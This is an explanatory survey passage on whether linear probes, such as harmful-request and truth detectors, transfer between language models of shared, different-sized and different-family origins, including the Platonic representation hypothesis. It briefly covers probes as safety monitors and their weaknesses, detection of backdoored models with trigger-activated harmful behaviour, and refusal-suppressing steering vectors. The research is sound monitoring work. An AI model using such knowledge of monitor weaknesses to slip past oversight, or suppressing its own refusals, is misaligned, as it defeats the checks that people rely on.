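A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights and largely keeps the same activation coordinates, so a probe trained on the base model may work on the fine-tuned one without a map between their activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested this on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Probes trained on each base model to detect harmful requests were applied unchanged to two of its successors, a chat version and a reasoning model trained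 on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The probes' training prompts came from XSTest, in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words.

The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed only by between −0.011 and +0.027. If two classes have normally distributed scores whose averages are d′ standard deviations apart, AUROC is Φ(d′/√2). A rotation of 30 degrees leaves cos 30°, or 87 percent, of the difference along the old direction. If the spread stays the same, d′ falls from 3 to 2.6, for example, and AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.967. The probes on the distilled models kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, more than the 82 to 86 percent expected from their rotations alone. Part of the rotation was along directions in which the prompts hardly vary.

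Successful transfer shows that two models share whatever the probe detects, which may not be the intended property. On a separate set of prompts, these probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sound harmful. Both models process the same words, so a probe that relies on wording can transfer just as well as one that detects a representation of harm.

The position of the activation also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base and fully trained checkpoints. At the text's own tokens, this lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth, though by 0.54 in one model's top layers. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the fully trained checkpoint were less accurate than those for the base model in four of six families, on at least one collection of texts.

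A probe seems to transfer without a map only between models that share starting weights. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models with hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger switches on. The directions they used to detect this behaviour worked across models with different hidden goals but the same base model, and failed across different base models.

### Models of different sizes

Models in one family usually share training data and a tokeniser but differ in width, so applying one model's probe to another requires a map between their activation spaces. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps (linear maps with a constant offset) in both directions between pairs of models. They mapped the activations of Pythia's 160-million-parameter model into the space of the 70-million-parameter one and applied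 the smaller model's probes. Averaged over eight classification datasets, accuracy was close to that of probes trained on the larger model.

The maps preserved less of what the models need to predict text. Chen and colleagues ran the early layers of one model, mapped the result into another model and ran that model's later layers. With small GPT-2 mapped into medium GPT-2, the loss was 3.08, worse than the medium model alone (2.77) and no better than the small one (3.07). For the Pythia pair, the loss was 3.99, worse than either model alone (3.60 and 3.14). So a map can be good enough for a probe of a simple property and still lose much of what the receiving model uses.

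Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that an affine map connects any two models with the same tokeniser and training data. They tested this by moving steering vectors, not probes, between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. A vector that suppresses refusals worked about as well after mapping as one computed in the target model. However, their formula adds the map's offset to each steering vector. A steering vector is a change in activation, and the offset cancels out when a change is mapped, so some of the effect could come from the added offset.

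Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also moved steering vectors between models, mainly with a nonlinear autoencoder. They got mixed or negative results with affine maps, according to Bello and colleagues. They also fitted their maps on the same data they used to find the steering vectors, which makes success harder to interpret. Neither set of steering results measures how accurate a probe would be after mapping.

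### Models from different families

Sadeghi and Becker compared instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted affine maps on 12,800 Wikipedia passages, without labels for truth or sentiment, and used the maps to transfer probes for both properties between every pair of models. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the target probe's AUROC above the chance level of 0.5. If the target's own probe scored 0.96, a transferred probe that kept 85 percent would score 0.89.

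These percentages overstate how well the probes transferred, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. Measured by d′, the transferred probes kept 65 to 79 percent of the separation. Steering vectors kept 44 to 93 percent of their effect. The twelve comparisons involve only three models and two properties, so they are far from independent.

Bakker and Louizos run the same 300 to 600 texts, called anchors, through every model, then describe each new text by the angles between its activation and those of the anchors. This avoids fitting a map between models. Rotation does not change angles, so two models whose activations differ only by a rotation give a text the same description. They also join the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring angles, so they do not need to decide which layers correspond.

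The table gives average AUROCs for a probe trained on the target model and for one trained on another model, both using anchors. Bakker and Louizos chose the source of the second probe by testing it on other models, without using the target's labels.

| What the probe predicts | Target's own probe | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers is correct, MMLU | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Which of two answers is correct, TruthfulQA | 89.1 | 73.1 |
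| Whether a response is unsafe, BeaverTails | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Whether a response is unsafe, Toxic-chat | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Whether a mathematical solution will be correct | 81.8 | 78.0 |

Most of the loss on TruthfulQA came from Llama-3.2-3B, where every probe from another model scored near chance although the model's own probe worked well. The mathematics probes from other models failed on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with an AUROC of 52.4, while probes trained on GPT-OSS reached about 78.5. A failed transfer is therefore no evidence that the second model lacks the property. Probes for correct answers to trivia questions did transfer to GPT-OSS-20B, with an average AUROC of 94.4.

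Transfer can also depend on which model the probe comes from. On MMLU, a probe from a Llama model with one billion parameters scored 94.8 when applied to a Llama model with 70 billion, close to the 96.0 of the larger model's own probe. A probe transferred from the larger model to the smaller one scored near chance. The smaller model's own probe reached only 68.2, so there was less information in that model for a probe to find.

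### The Platonic representation hypothesis

One explanation for transfer between families is that capable models come to represent the world in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms. It surveys earlier evidence of convergence and reports that as vision and language models get larger, they agree more with each other on which items are similar.

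Their best-known measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of n items, such as an image and its caption, researchers find the k items closest to it in each model. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours of item i, then

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If two models share three of ten neighbours on average, the overlap is 0.3. The expected overlap for unrelated models is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 items. The models' coordinates don't need to match, because rotating a model's activations leaves the neighbours unchanged.

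Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the models. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, instead of only neighbours, give positive scores even for unrelated models. These scores grow roughly in proportion to the width of the activations divided by the number of items. Depth adds a second bias, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best match will tend to be higher for the deeper models by chance.

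Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the items in one model so that they no longer correspond to those in the other. They repeat the full comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, and count only similarity above what shuffled data usually produce. After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. Vision and language models still shared many of the same neighbours for each item, but the distances between neighbours no longer matched. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other, and present it as a refinement of the earlier findings.

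*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly reports that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap. Bakker and Louizos offer some support for a shared arrangement among language models. They hid which anchors corresponded in two models, then tried to match them using only the distances between anchors. They matched 20.7 percent correctly, compared with 0.16 percent expected by chance.

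Other critics object to the philosophical claim. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations cannot converge to the probability distribution of events in the world, because that distribution is not itself a representation, but it keeps the weaker claim that models share a semantic structure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures can't determine what a representation is about, since models may agree because of a spurious correlation. Spurious correlations can mislead probes too, as when the harmful-request probes reacted to alarming words.

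### Why similar models may not share a probe direction

A probe may fail to transfer between two models even if their activations are very similar on average, because the probe uses only one direction. Suppose model A's activations vary equally along 100 directions, one of which represents whether a statement is true. Model B matches the other 99, but its hundredth direction represents something unrelated. A linear map between the models would explain 99 percent of the variance, but A's truth probe would do no better than guessing on B.

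A probe can also transfer well through a map that fits poorly overall. Sadeghi and Becker's map from Gemma to Qwen explained only 13 percent of the variance in activations for statements from TruthfulQA, but Qwen's truth probe kept 88 percent of its above-chance AUROC when applied to Gemma through this map.

Neighbour overlap also ignores how groups of items are arranged. For example, model A might represent statements as four tight clusters along a line, in the order true, true, false, false, so that a single threshold separates true from false. If model B has the same clusters in the order true, false, true, false, each statement can keep exactly the same neighbours, but no single threshold works. So even if the Aristotelian hypothesis is right, it does not imply that linear probes transfer.

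### When the map learns the task

A map can also make transfer look more successful than it is. Leaving aside the offset, Sadeghi and Becker fit each map M from B to A by minimising the sum of ‖h_A − Mh_B‖² plus a penalty on large weights. If w is the direction of A's probe, the transferred direction Mᵀw is then the v that minimises the sum of (w · h_A − v · h_B)² plus the same kind of penalty. Transferring the probe is therefore equivalent to training a new linear probe on B with the scores of A's probe as labels.

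If researchers fit the map on the probing dataset, those scores are close to the true labels. Success then shows little more than that a new probe can find the property in B, which is the weaker kind of generalisation. Success is more informative if researchers fit the map on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, because the map is then less likely to learn the task.

Nonlinear maps carry a greater risk of computing the property themselves. Even an untrained network preserves much of the information about which words it received, so a sufficiently flexible map could compute the property from that information and supply it to A's probe. Requiring the map to be invertible would not prevent this. In the earlier fine-tuning example, where a model stores s and z × s, an invertible map could multiply the two to make z readable by a linear probe. Researchers could check for this by fitting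 the same kind of map to an untrained copy of model B. If A's probe works equally well through that map, its success on the trained model is not evidence that B learned to encode the property.
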